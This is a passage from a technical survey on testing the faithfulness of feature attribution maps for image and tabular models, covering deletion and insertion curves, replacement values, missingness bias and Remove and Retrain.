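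*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion tends to favour sharp maps that pick out a few decisive regions, while insertion tends to favour more spread-out maps, because restoring secondary evidence early helps the network recognise an image that starts almost empty. When the researchers made one method's maps sharper, its deletion score improved slightly, from 0.097 to 0.090, but its insertion score worsened from 0.40 to 0.34. They prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image. Their own method also did best on deletion, but the argument holds regardless.

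### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing the most relevant features first mainly tests whether they are necessary, meaning that the prediction breaks without them. Removing the least relevant features first, or restoring the most relevant first, mainly tests whether the most relevant features are sufficient, meaning that keeping them preserves the prediction even when everything else is removed.

A tester can also keep or remove the top features in a single step. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines one score as the model's loss of confidence when only the top k features remain, and another as the loss when those features are missing. A good map should produce a small loss on the first score and a large loss on the second.

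When someone says that a feature "mattered", they could mean that it was necessary for the prediction or that it was sufficient. If a classifier recognises a bicycle only when it detects both a wheel and a handlebar, each feature is necessary but not sufficient, and removing either one changes the prediction. If a classifier recognises a dog from either its head or its tail, each feature is sufficient but not necessary, and removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged.

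### When either of two features is enough

The dog classifier behaves like a logical OR, which causes trouble for removal tests. Let a stand for the head, b for the tail and c for the snow, which the model ignores. The output is the larger of a and b, and all three inputs equal 1. Removing either a or b alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that whichever feature the tester removes first appears to be useless.

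The observation is correct because neither feature is necessary, but it is a mistake to conclude that the model did not use them. This mistake also affects comparisons between maps, as this table shows. The last column gives the area between the curves, defined by Samek and colleagues, which is the average gap between the outputs in the two orders of removal. Larger values are better.

| Map's ranking | Outputs, most relevant first | Area (AOPC) | Outputs, least relevant first | Area between the curves |
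|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, tail, snow | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| head, snow, tail | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| snow, head, tail | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −0.25 |

Removing the most relevant features first gives the same result for the second and third rankings, although one starts with the head and the other with the irrelevant snow. Removing the least relevant features first distinguishes these two but not the first and second. Only combining both orders distinguishes all three rankings and places the best one first.

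Removing features in both orders also helps when the model needs two features together, as with the bicycle. If the tester starts from the top of the ranking, the prediction fails once the wheel is removed, and removing the handlebar later has no further effect. The test therefore misses the error in a map that ranks the handlebar last. Starting from the bottom reveals the error, because the handlebar is removed first and the prediction fails immediately.

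Another remedy is to remove features in groups. Removing the head and tail together lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing either of them with the snow has no effect, so the head and tail can substitute for each other. The number of groups makes this difficult. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and testing every pair would still miss a case where any one of three features is enough. Testers therefore remove whole regions or sample groups at random.

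The result then depends on the chosen size of the region. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes. The resulting maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

The same problem appears in milder form when two features are similar but not identical. *TempShap* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment with two equally noisy copies of the signal that determined the target, plus six irrelevant features. Removing one feature at a time credited the two copies with about half of their combined value. A method based on Shapley values, which also measures each feature's effect when others are already missing, credited them with approximately all of it. When the researchers reduced the correlation between the copies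 to 0.20, the two methods gave indistinguishable results.

### Testing the scores as well as the ranking

A removal curve cannot show whether a score of 3 really means three times as much as a score of 1. To test this, Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called sensitivity-n. A map satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the scores in the group add up to the change in output when the tester removes the whole group:

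Σᵢ∈S φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without S), for every group S of n features

Here, φᵢ is the score of feature i. In the linear example, the map (3, 2, 1, 0) satisfies this for every n. For instance, removing a and c lowers the output by 4, which is the sum of their scores, 3 and 1.

No map can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n in the dog example. Removing only the head or only the tail leaves the output unchanged, so each must have a score of 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so their scores must also add up to 1, which is impossible. The conflict arises because the map gives each feature only one number, which cannot show how features interact. Ancona and colleagues proved that five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion of single features, satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

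Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each value of n, they removed 100 random groups of n pixels or words, calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output, and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs. Occlusion did best for very small groups because its scores are, by definition, the effects of removing one feature. Its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, and they recommend methods such as Integrated Gradients for capturing the joint effects of many features.

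A removal curve for a handwritten zero showed the same pattern. Removing pixels in Occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients' order had lowered it more. Integrated Gradients had given high scores to the empty centre of the zero, where a single pixel has little influence but many pixels together have a lot. Occlusion would therefore score better in a test that stopped after 10 pixels, and Integrated Gradients in one that stopped after 100.

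Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation in nearly the same way. The tester fixes one group size, samples random groups of that size, and sets the features in each group to a chosen replacement value. The tester then correlates each group's summed scores with the resulting change in output. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate because the sample includes only some of the possible groups. The chosen size also matters because occlusion and Integrated Gradients do well at different sizes.

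Correlation ignores scale. The map (6, 4, 2, 0) doubles every correct score in the linear example, yet its correlation is still a perfect 1. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, penalises this kind of error. The tester makes a random change I to the input, uses the map φ to predict the effect on the output, and averages the squared error of the prediction:

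Infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

A lower infidelity is better. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the correct map has an infidelity of 0. The doubled map makes errors of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3.5.

The result depends heavily on which changes the tester makes. Suppose the only change is to set all four features to 0 at once. The output falls by 6, so any map whose scores add up to 6 has an infidelity of 0. This includes (0, 0, 0, 6), which assigns the entire score to the one feature that the model doesn't use.

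Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar methods are optimal for particular kinds of change. If the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity. If the tester removes whole features one at a time, the best map, once multiplied by the input, is the occlusion map. If the tester removes groups of features drawn from a certain distribution, the best map multiplied by the input gives Shapley values. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing random squares rather than scattered pixels, because the surrounding pixels reveal most of what a few scattered pixels contained.

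### The best map depends on the test

These measures can rank the same maps in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this with a model of four features that outputs 20 when all of them are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three maps. Infidelity is calculated for removing one feature at a time, and the last two columns show how far the output falls.

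| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Keep only the top two (lower is better) | Remove the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves almost none of the output. The model is ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output. The tests disagree only because the features interact.

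Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general demand for faithfulness is incomplete. A map has to be accurate about the model, but its numbers alone don't show whether they are meant to predict the effect of each change, identify features that the prediction depends on, or identify features that are enough to support it. On this view, a tester should choose the measure that fits the map's intended use instead of looking for a single correct measure.

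In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan applicant must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by their Shapley values, relative to the profile of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this procedure ranks the possible lists of reasons in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. For an applicant who wants to know which changes would have led to approval, a necessity test comes closer to an answer.

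Some tests may suit a given purpose better than others. The choice of test can also bias the result in the same way as the choice of attribution method, so running several tests and reporting only the most flattering result can be misleading.

### Choosing on some examples and testing on others

A removal test involves many choices: the attribution method and its settings, the replacement value, the size of the regions, the number of steps and the score. A held-out protocol keeps the search for a good combination from inflating the result:

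1. Set aside a group of test examples that the model did not see in training. If several examples come from the same patient, put all of them on the same side of the split.
2. Use the remaining examples to choose the attribution method, its settings, the replacement value, the region size, the number of steps and the score.
3. Freeze these choices and write them down.
4. Run the removal test once on the test examples, using both the map and a random ranking of the same regions.
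5. Report the average difference between the map and the random ranking, with a confidence interval.

A calculation shows why the split is needed. Suppose ten methods are equally good, and each would score 0.30 on an unlimited supply of examples, where higher is better. On the available examples, each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of ten such errors is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest score should be about 0.30 + 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.33. The method with that score is still expected to score 0.30 on new examples, because its apparent advantage of 0.03 came entirely from choosing the highest score.

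The bias grows with the number of attempts. With 100 equally good combinations, the expected best is about 0.35. The bias shrinks when the errors are correlated, as they often are when all the methods run on the same images. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors of ten methods, the expected best is about 0.315. A tester rarely knows this correlation, so using new examples is safer than trying to subtract the bias.

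If the tester changes a setting after seeing the result and runs the test again, they are using the test examples to choose the setting. An unbiased second test then needs a new set of unused examples.

### How certain is the difference?

Scores vary widely from one image to the next, so an average without an interval can mislead. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports insertion scores averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. RISE scored 0.50, LIME 0.34, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation 0.28 and Integrated Gradients 0.27, with spreads between 0.19 and 0.26. If the spreads are standard deviations across images, the standard error of each average is about a tenth as large, because the square root of 100 is 10.

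RISE's lead of 0.16 over LIME then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.23, which is convincing. The lead of 0.01 for layer-wise relevance propagation over Integrated Gradients has an interval of about −0.05 to 0.07, so the data do not show which is better. These intervals treat the averages as independent, but every method ran on the same photographs. It would be better to calculate the difference between two methods on each photograph and find the interval for the average difference. This removes the variation caused by some photographs being easier than others.

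Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.1076 ± 0.0005 for RISE. The ± 0.0005 is the variation between three runs with different random masks, so it shows that the method is repeatable on those images. Estimating how much the score might change with a different sample of images requires measuring the variation between images.

A map has an unfair advantage over a random ranking if it removes solid blocks while the ranking removes scattered single pixels. The network can often fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, so removing solid blocks would do more damage even in the wrong places. Shuffling the same blocks gives a fairer control. Averaging over several random orders for each image also reduces the effect of any one lucky or unlucky shuffle.

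Even a narrow interval applies only to the kind of examples in the test. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats faithfulness as a quantity that testers estimate from samples, and notes that its value depends on the data. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) warns that removing a feature from a fixed model may preserve every decision on a benchmark and still change a decision on some other permitted input. It gives the example of a delivery form with one field for the address and another for whether the recipient must sign. If no order in the test required a signature, the signature field would look irrelevant, but removing it would cause later parcels that need a signature to be delivered without one.

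## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

An image network such as VGG-16 accepts only images of a fixed size, with three colour values per pixel. Its first layer computes weighted sums of these values, and no value means "absent", so a tester has to remove a pixel by overwriting it with another value. Black is a colour like any other, and zero can be a rare value. In Bach and colleagues' images of digits, where 1 stood for black and −1 for white, zero would be a shade of grey that hardly ever occurs.

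The score may fall after a replacement because the network has lost evidence, which is the effect the tester wants to measure. But it may also fall because the altered image is unlike any in the network's training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 had recognised the original, but it classified the altered copies as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It made such mistakes whether the black squares covered the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. A removal test would have recorded a large fall each time, so even a worthless map would have scored well. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise attributes the fall in pixel-flipping tests partly to lost information and partly to distribution shift.

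### Even a linear model gives two answers

The replacement value matters even when the model is too simple to behave erratically on unusual inputs. For example, the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 1.3 for the input (0.2, 0.9). The table shows how much the output falls when a tester replaces only one feature.

| Replacement value | Fall from replacing x₁ | Fall from replacing x₂ | More important feature |
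|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | x₂ |
| −0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Tie |
| −1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | x₁ |

Replacing feature i with the value r lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − r), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. With r = 0, x₂ ranks first because it is much further from zero. As r moves further from both values, the ratio of their distances from r approaches 1, so the larger weight decides the order. Neither ranking is wrong; if the features were standardized blood measurements, r = 0 would compare this patient with an average patient, and r = −1 with one who is one standard deviation below average on each measurement.

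*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses linear models to show that the replacement value can determine which attribution method scores best on a deletion test. When the replacement value is zero, the best possible order ranks features by wᵢxᵢ, the feature's weight times its value. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all produce this order. Plain gradients rank by wᵢ alone, so they can score worse.

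Their second result, that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal when the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature, needs a correction. The noise averages ½, so adding it raises the expected output by wᵢ/2, but a good deletion score requires the output to fall. In the example above, altering x₁ first gives average outputs of 2.3 and then 2.8. Altering x₂ first gives 1.8 and then 2.8, which is the better score. Ranking by weight is therefore the worst order when the tester adds the noise and the best when the tester subtracts it. The corrected result still supports the broader conclusion that the best method depends on the replacement.

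### Fifteen methods and eleven replacements

Picard and colleagues found the same dependence in a deep network. They ran the deletion test on ResNet-50 with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated it with different replacements, including fixed colours, random noise, the image's average colour, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favourite method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

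The insertion test gave much steadier rankings. Picard and colleagues, who compared 11 replacements on a total of 14,000 maps, argue that this stability has a bad cause, which weakens it as a reason to prefer insertion.

They measured how strange an altered image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close. The 80% is approximate because the distance has no natural cut-off between familiar and strange images. Every insertion test starts with an image that contains only the replacement, so the highest-scoring methods are those that bring the image close to the training data in the fewest steps. How quickly a method does this may be consistent without being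 a good measure of faithfulness.

The problem also occurs on a vision transformer, a kind of network that divides the image into patches. Picard and colleagues tested nine replacements on 6,000 maps. Compared with ResNet-50, deletion was equally unstable and insertion was less stable.

### Removing information without creating a strange image

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell as the replacement covered more of the image, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the common replacements did well on both, since those that removed information efficiently also pushed the image further from the training data.

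The network treated some replacements as evidence for a class. When Picard and colleagues gave it images made entirely of the replacement, it confidently assigned most of them to a class. An image that looks empty to a person may therefore still contain features that the network uses.

They solve this by computing a separate "empty" image for each network. They adjust an image until the activations entering the last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the class scores come only from that layer's constants. To keep the image from becoming too unnatural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjust only how the frequencies line up. The resulting images look very different between networks.

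This replacement achieved a better trade-off than the existing ones. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because an image with zero activations should do well on both measures almost by design. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the best image. A better trade-off also does not show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct. Pasting parts of an "empty" image into a photograph still creates unnatural borders.

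### Does the model still recognise the image?

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) use the model's predictions to measure the effect of a replacement. They remove regions in random order and record the probability of the originally predicted class after each step. They call the average of these probabilities the reference-out-of-model-scope score. It equals the area under the curve for a random ranking, so any removal test with a random control already produces it. A high score means the model can still recognise the image from what remains, which they take as a sign that the replacement is reliable.

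The score depends on the model's training. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, covering regions of photographs with the dataset's average colour. The standard network's confidence in the original class soon fell. The other network's training had included heavily altered images, and its confidence stayed high even when much of the photograph was covered. A person could not have predicted this difference by looking at the altered photographs.

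However, the score cannot distinguish a harmless replacement from an ineffective one. A replacement that left every pixel unchanged would get the highest possible score, but Picard and colleagues would count the same result as a failure to remove information. A high score is therefore useful only if the tester has another reason to think the information is gone.

Blücher and colleagues then tested how much these choices affect the ranking of attribution methods. They combined five replacements, four region sizes and two networks into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank five methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant regions were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. In set-ups with low recognition scores, the random baseline consistently beat established methods, which is strong evidence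 that those set-ups did not measure faithfulness.

### Combining both orders of removal

To reduce the disagreement, Blücher and colleagues combine both removal orders in the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). It is essentially Samek and colleagues' area between the curves, which is the area for removing the least relevant regions first minus the area for removing the most relevant first.

This helps because the replacement limits how far a map can beat a random ranking. Suppose a crude replacement gives the random ranking an area of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the most relevant regions first can lower the area by at most 0.2, while removing the least relevant first can raise it by up to 0.8. If a gentle replacement gives a random area of 0.8 instead, the two limits swap. They always add up to 1, so the combined score has the same range whatever the replacement.

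The 40 set-ups produced only 7 distinct rankings under the combined score, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided measures.

Picard and colleagues repeated the analysis with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods, and the rankings still depended on the replacement. They concluded that the combined score was as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attributed the difference in results to Blücher and colleagues not including replacements that remove information thoroughly. That is plausible, but the larger set of methods may also have contributed, because methods with similar scores are more likely to swap places when there are more of them. Combining both orders is a sensible precaution, but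 the choice of replacement still matters. Even if all set-ups gave the same ranking, it could be wrong.

### Constants, noise and blur

Replacing removed pixels with a constant colour takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but the colour itself can count as evidence for a class. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a photograph classified as an ibex, a wild goat. With each of several masking values, the set they found was a few background pixels that included no part of the animal. Across three networks and three datasets, no masking value was consistently the best.

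Using other colours or noise does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues replaced patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel, and all three affected ResNet-50 much as black patches did. Even real image content can mislead a network. Blücher and colleagues filled regions with the corresponding parts of a random training photograph. These patches were natural by themselves but contradicted the rest of the image, and the network soon lost confidence in the original class.

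In Jain and colleagues' experiments, blurring disturbed ResNet-50 less than colours or noise did, but it also removed less information. The researchers could still roughly tell what many of the photographs showed after blurring them completely. Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion test starts from a blurred copy, so the network may already have useful evidence before the tester restores any pixels.

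The size of the removed regions also affects how disruptive a replacement is. Blücher and colleagues found that constant colours were less disruptive when they covered a few large regions than when they covered many small ones. Replacements that continue the surrounding image were less disruptive when the regions were small and numerous, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly.

An attribution method may use a replacement value of its own, and a test tends to favour methods whose replacement matches the test's. Blücher and colleagues filled removed regions from the surrounding pixels and scored several methods with the symmetric relevance gain. Shapley values scored 0.47 when their calculation used the same kind of filling, and 0.40 when it used the average colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the other methods, scored 0.35, so Shapley values did better even without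 the match.

### Generative infilling

Infilling programs estimate the missing region from the rest of the image. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues used a simple version to avoid obvious artefacts. More recent work uses diffusion models, which generate realistic images. Blücher and colleagues tested five replacements and found that infilling with a diffusion model left the original class most recognisable.

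Realistic images can still give misleading results. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If a tester removes the snow, the infilling program paints new snow to match the dog and the rest of the winter landscape. The prediction stays the same, and the map that correctly highlighted the snow gets a poor score. If the tester removes the dog instead, the program may fill the gap with even more snow. In another of their examples, a diffusion model reconstructed nearly the same picture after two very different patterns of removal, so two different maps would have received similar deletion scores.

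The same problem arises without images, for example when a model reads only sensor A of the two identical temperature sensors. If a tester removes A, a good infilling program will copy its value from sensor B, so the output will not change and A will appear irrelevant, although it is the only feature the model uses. Replacing A with a constant would reveal the model's dependence on it. Infilling is therefore better suited to testing whether a feature contains information that the other features lack.

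Infilling also adds a second model that can fail. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four infilling models on photographs for a seal detector. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often left unrealistic or incomplete patches, and SDXL was inconsistent. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion after looking at the results. Visual inspection can catch obvious failures, but it cannot show that the detector responds to the altered images as it would to ordinary photographs.

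### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

Some networks can process an image with parts missing. A vision transformer typically cuts a photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each into a list of numbers called a token, which also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can leave some out instead of replacing the pixels. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides its filters across a continuous grid, so the tester has to fill the removed area with other pixel values.

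Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out half of each image at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this distortion missingness bias. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the network's new answers were already largely unrelated to its original ones. The transformer with missing tokens kept most of its predictions until more of the image was removed, and when its answer changed, it usually chose a related class.

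They then ran a removal test that compared four rankings of patches. Three came from LIME's maps of the network under test, a copy of it with a different random starting point, and the other type of network. The fourth was random. On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish the network's own map from a random ranking. On the transformer, the network's own map changed the predictions fastest and the copy's map came second, while the other two rankings had little effect.

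LIME also blacks out patches to compute its scores, so the bias can corrupt its maps of ResNet-50 as well as the test. The result therefore does not prove that the maps were good and the test was bad. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different masking colours, the lists of top patches agreed little more than random lists would. Retraining ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images made the four rankings distinguishable.

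Part of the transformer's advantage comes from the network itself. Even when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of leaving out their tokens, the transformer was much less biased than ResNet-50, though leaving out tokens worked better still. A transformer they trained with half the tokens missing behaved much like the ordinary one, which suggests that missing tokens are not very disruptive. But the remaining tokens still encode their positions, so the network can use the shape of the gap.

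### Later evidence from medical images

Blacking out patches can still distort a transformer's predictions. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested relevance maps for a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared replacing patches with each of three constant values to attention masking, which leaves the selected patches out of the transformer's calculations. The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) for a random ranking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

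| Replacement | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Both maps barely beat the random ranking with black patches but beat it easily with attention masking. The maps' scores hardly changed between these two rows. Most of the difference came from the random ranking's score, because black patches did nearly as much damage in random places as in the highlighted ones. Grad-CAM's score alone would not have shown how much the random ranking changed.

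"Black" here meant a value ten standard deviations below the average, darker than anything in the test scans. Replacing features with the lowest intensity in each scan gave a much clearer separation, so a constant within the normal range may be adequate for such images. The study covers only one task and 116 test scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them. This low accuracy does not invalidate the test, because a map can be faithful to a poor model, but the results may differ for a better one.

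*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* reports a similar failure on brain scans. A transformer correctly detected a tumour, but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing the share of predictions in each class before and after removal:

Bias = Σ q(c) × ln(q(c)/p(c))

Here, p(c) is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for altered images. If the model classifies 50% of the complete scans as healthy but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Some of this bias may not be an error, because if random removal covers some of the tumours, a sensible model should classify more scans as healthy.

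The bias can be large even when a model has a built-in way of handling missing data. XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, accepts missing values directly, but relying on this ability increased the bias on two medical datasets. For convolutional networks, Chanchal and colleagues track the removed region through the layers and switch off the corresponding activations. This avoids choosing a replacement colour, but filters at the region's border combine removed and remaining pixels, so the separation is imperfect.

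The researchers who studied the brain scans propose correcting the model's outputs instead. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its class scores, so that an altered image tends to get the same answer as the complete one. This adjustment often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did. But the fitting favours the original answer even when the altered scan no longer contains the tumour, so the adjustment may hide some of the real losses of evidence that a removal test needs to detect.

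## Retraining without the highlighted features

A tester can avoid much of the distribution shift in removal tests by training a new model on images altered in the same way as the test images. If the new model still classifies held-out images accurately, the removed pixels contained little information that it could not find elsewhere.

### Remove and Retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this test under the name Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It works as follows:

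1. Train a network on the original images and use it to compute a relevance map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%, with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
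5. Repeat the training until there are five new networks, and average their accuracies.
6. Do the same for larger fractions of pixels.

If a relevance map is good, accuracy should fall quickly as the features it ranks highest are removed and the network is retrained. Hooker and colleagues included two controls, a random ranking and an edge filter. Neither depends on the trained network, so accuracy should fall faster with a useful map than with either control.

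They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, generated by this formula:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is 1 when the signal z is positive and 0 otherwise. The lists a and d each hold 16 fixed random numbers, but only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features contain any signal. The noise η affects all 16 features, and ε adds a little more noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made a worthless ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

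However, the fixed model did rely on those 12 features. The noise η is about ten times as strong as the signal, and a linear model can use the signal-free features to estimate η and subtract it from the others. Replacing the signal-free features with a constant spoils this subtraction. They are therefore relevant in the functional sense but barely relevant in the predictive sense, because a new model can do nearly as well without them. A faithful map of the original model could give them high scores, which would count as a mistake under ROAR.

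### Results on three photograph collections

The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring pixels, both by removing and by keeping the top-ranked pixels, at five fractions of the image. This produced 540 altered datasets, and training five networks on each required 2,700 runs.

The random ranking shows how much retraining matters. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the network's accuracy was 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced the fixed network's accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% evidently contained enough information to classify most photographs, so lost information cannot explain most of the fixed network's drop in accuracy.

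The table shows accuracy after retraining with the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. SmoothGrad-Squared is the variant of SmoothGrad that squares noisy maps before averaging them. VarGrad is similar but takes the variance of the maps.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
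| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad of gradients | 9.23% | 15.69% | 10.41% |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than both controls on every collection. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, but they left the reason for the difference to future work.

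*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar division on CIFAR-10. Removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not lower the retrained accuracy until 70% of them were gone. Since two groups found this division independently, a mistake in one group's software is unlikely to explain the poor results. Smoothing another method's maps improved that method's result, so blurred maps may have an advantage in this test.

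### The new model can use different features

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new model, although faithfulness concerns the original one. Sarpong and Commey still call it "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for distribution shift.

Suppose there are two equally common classes. Features A and B are identical and reveal the class perfectly, while C is noise. The original model uses only A. A model without A and B can't be expected to exceed 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after removing features from the top of three rankings.

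| Ranking | Fixed model, one removed | New model, one removed | New model, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A, B, C | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| B, A, C | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A correct map gives A all the credit and scores B and C at zero, so it produces one of the first two rankings at random. If it produces the first, it fails the retraining test completely because the new model switches to B. The third ranking starts with a feature that the original model never used, yet it does as well as the second.

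The risk of giving a correct map a poor score matters most when the map reveals a fault in the model. In the NeurIPS (2019) reviews of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, one reviewer described a model that classifies digits by decoy pixels in the corner of the image. A correct map highlights only the corner, but a new model trained without the corner can learn to read the digit instead, so accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly. A map that wrongly highlighted the digit as well would score better, because removing both would lower the new model's accuracy.

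Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundancy among the inputs can keep accuracy high. They argue that a fall in accuracy still supports the map, because the removed inputs were then very likely informative to the original model too. On this view, the test is inconclusive if accuracy stays high.

Even the good result depends on assuming that the original model used the removed features. A program that outlined the main object in every photograph, without using any network, would probably lower the retrained accuracy sharply. Its score would be the same whether the original network used the object or the background. The random ranking and the edge filter cannot expose this problem, but a control that outlines objects could.

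Redundancy is also common in tables of measurements. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, replacing continuous variables with their average and discrete ones with their most common value. Removing the highest-ranked variables reduced accuracy about as much as removing lower-ranked ones, possibly because combinations of the remaining variables could replace most of the removed ones. The paper also notes that ROAR measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a particular prediction.

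### Recomputing the map after each removal

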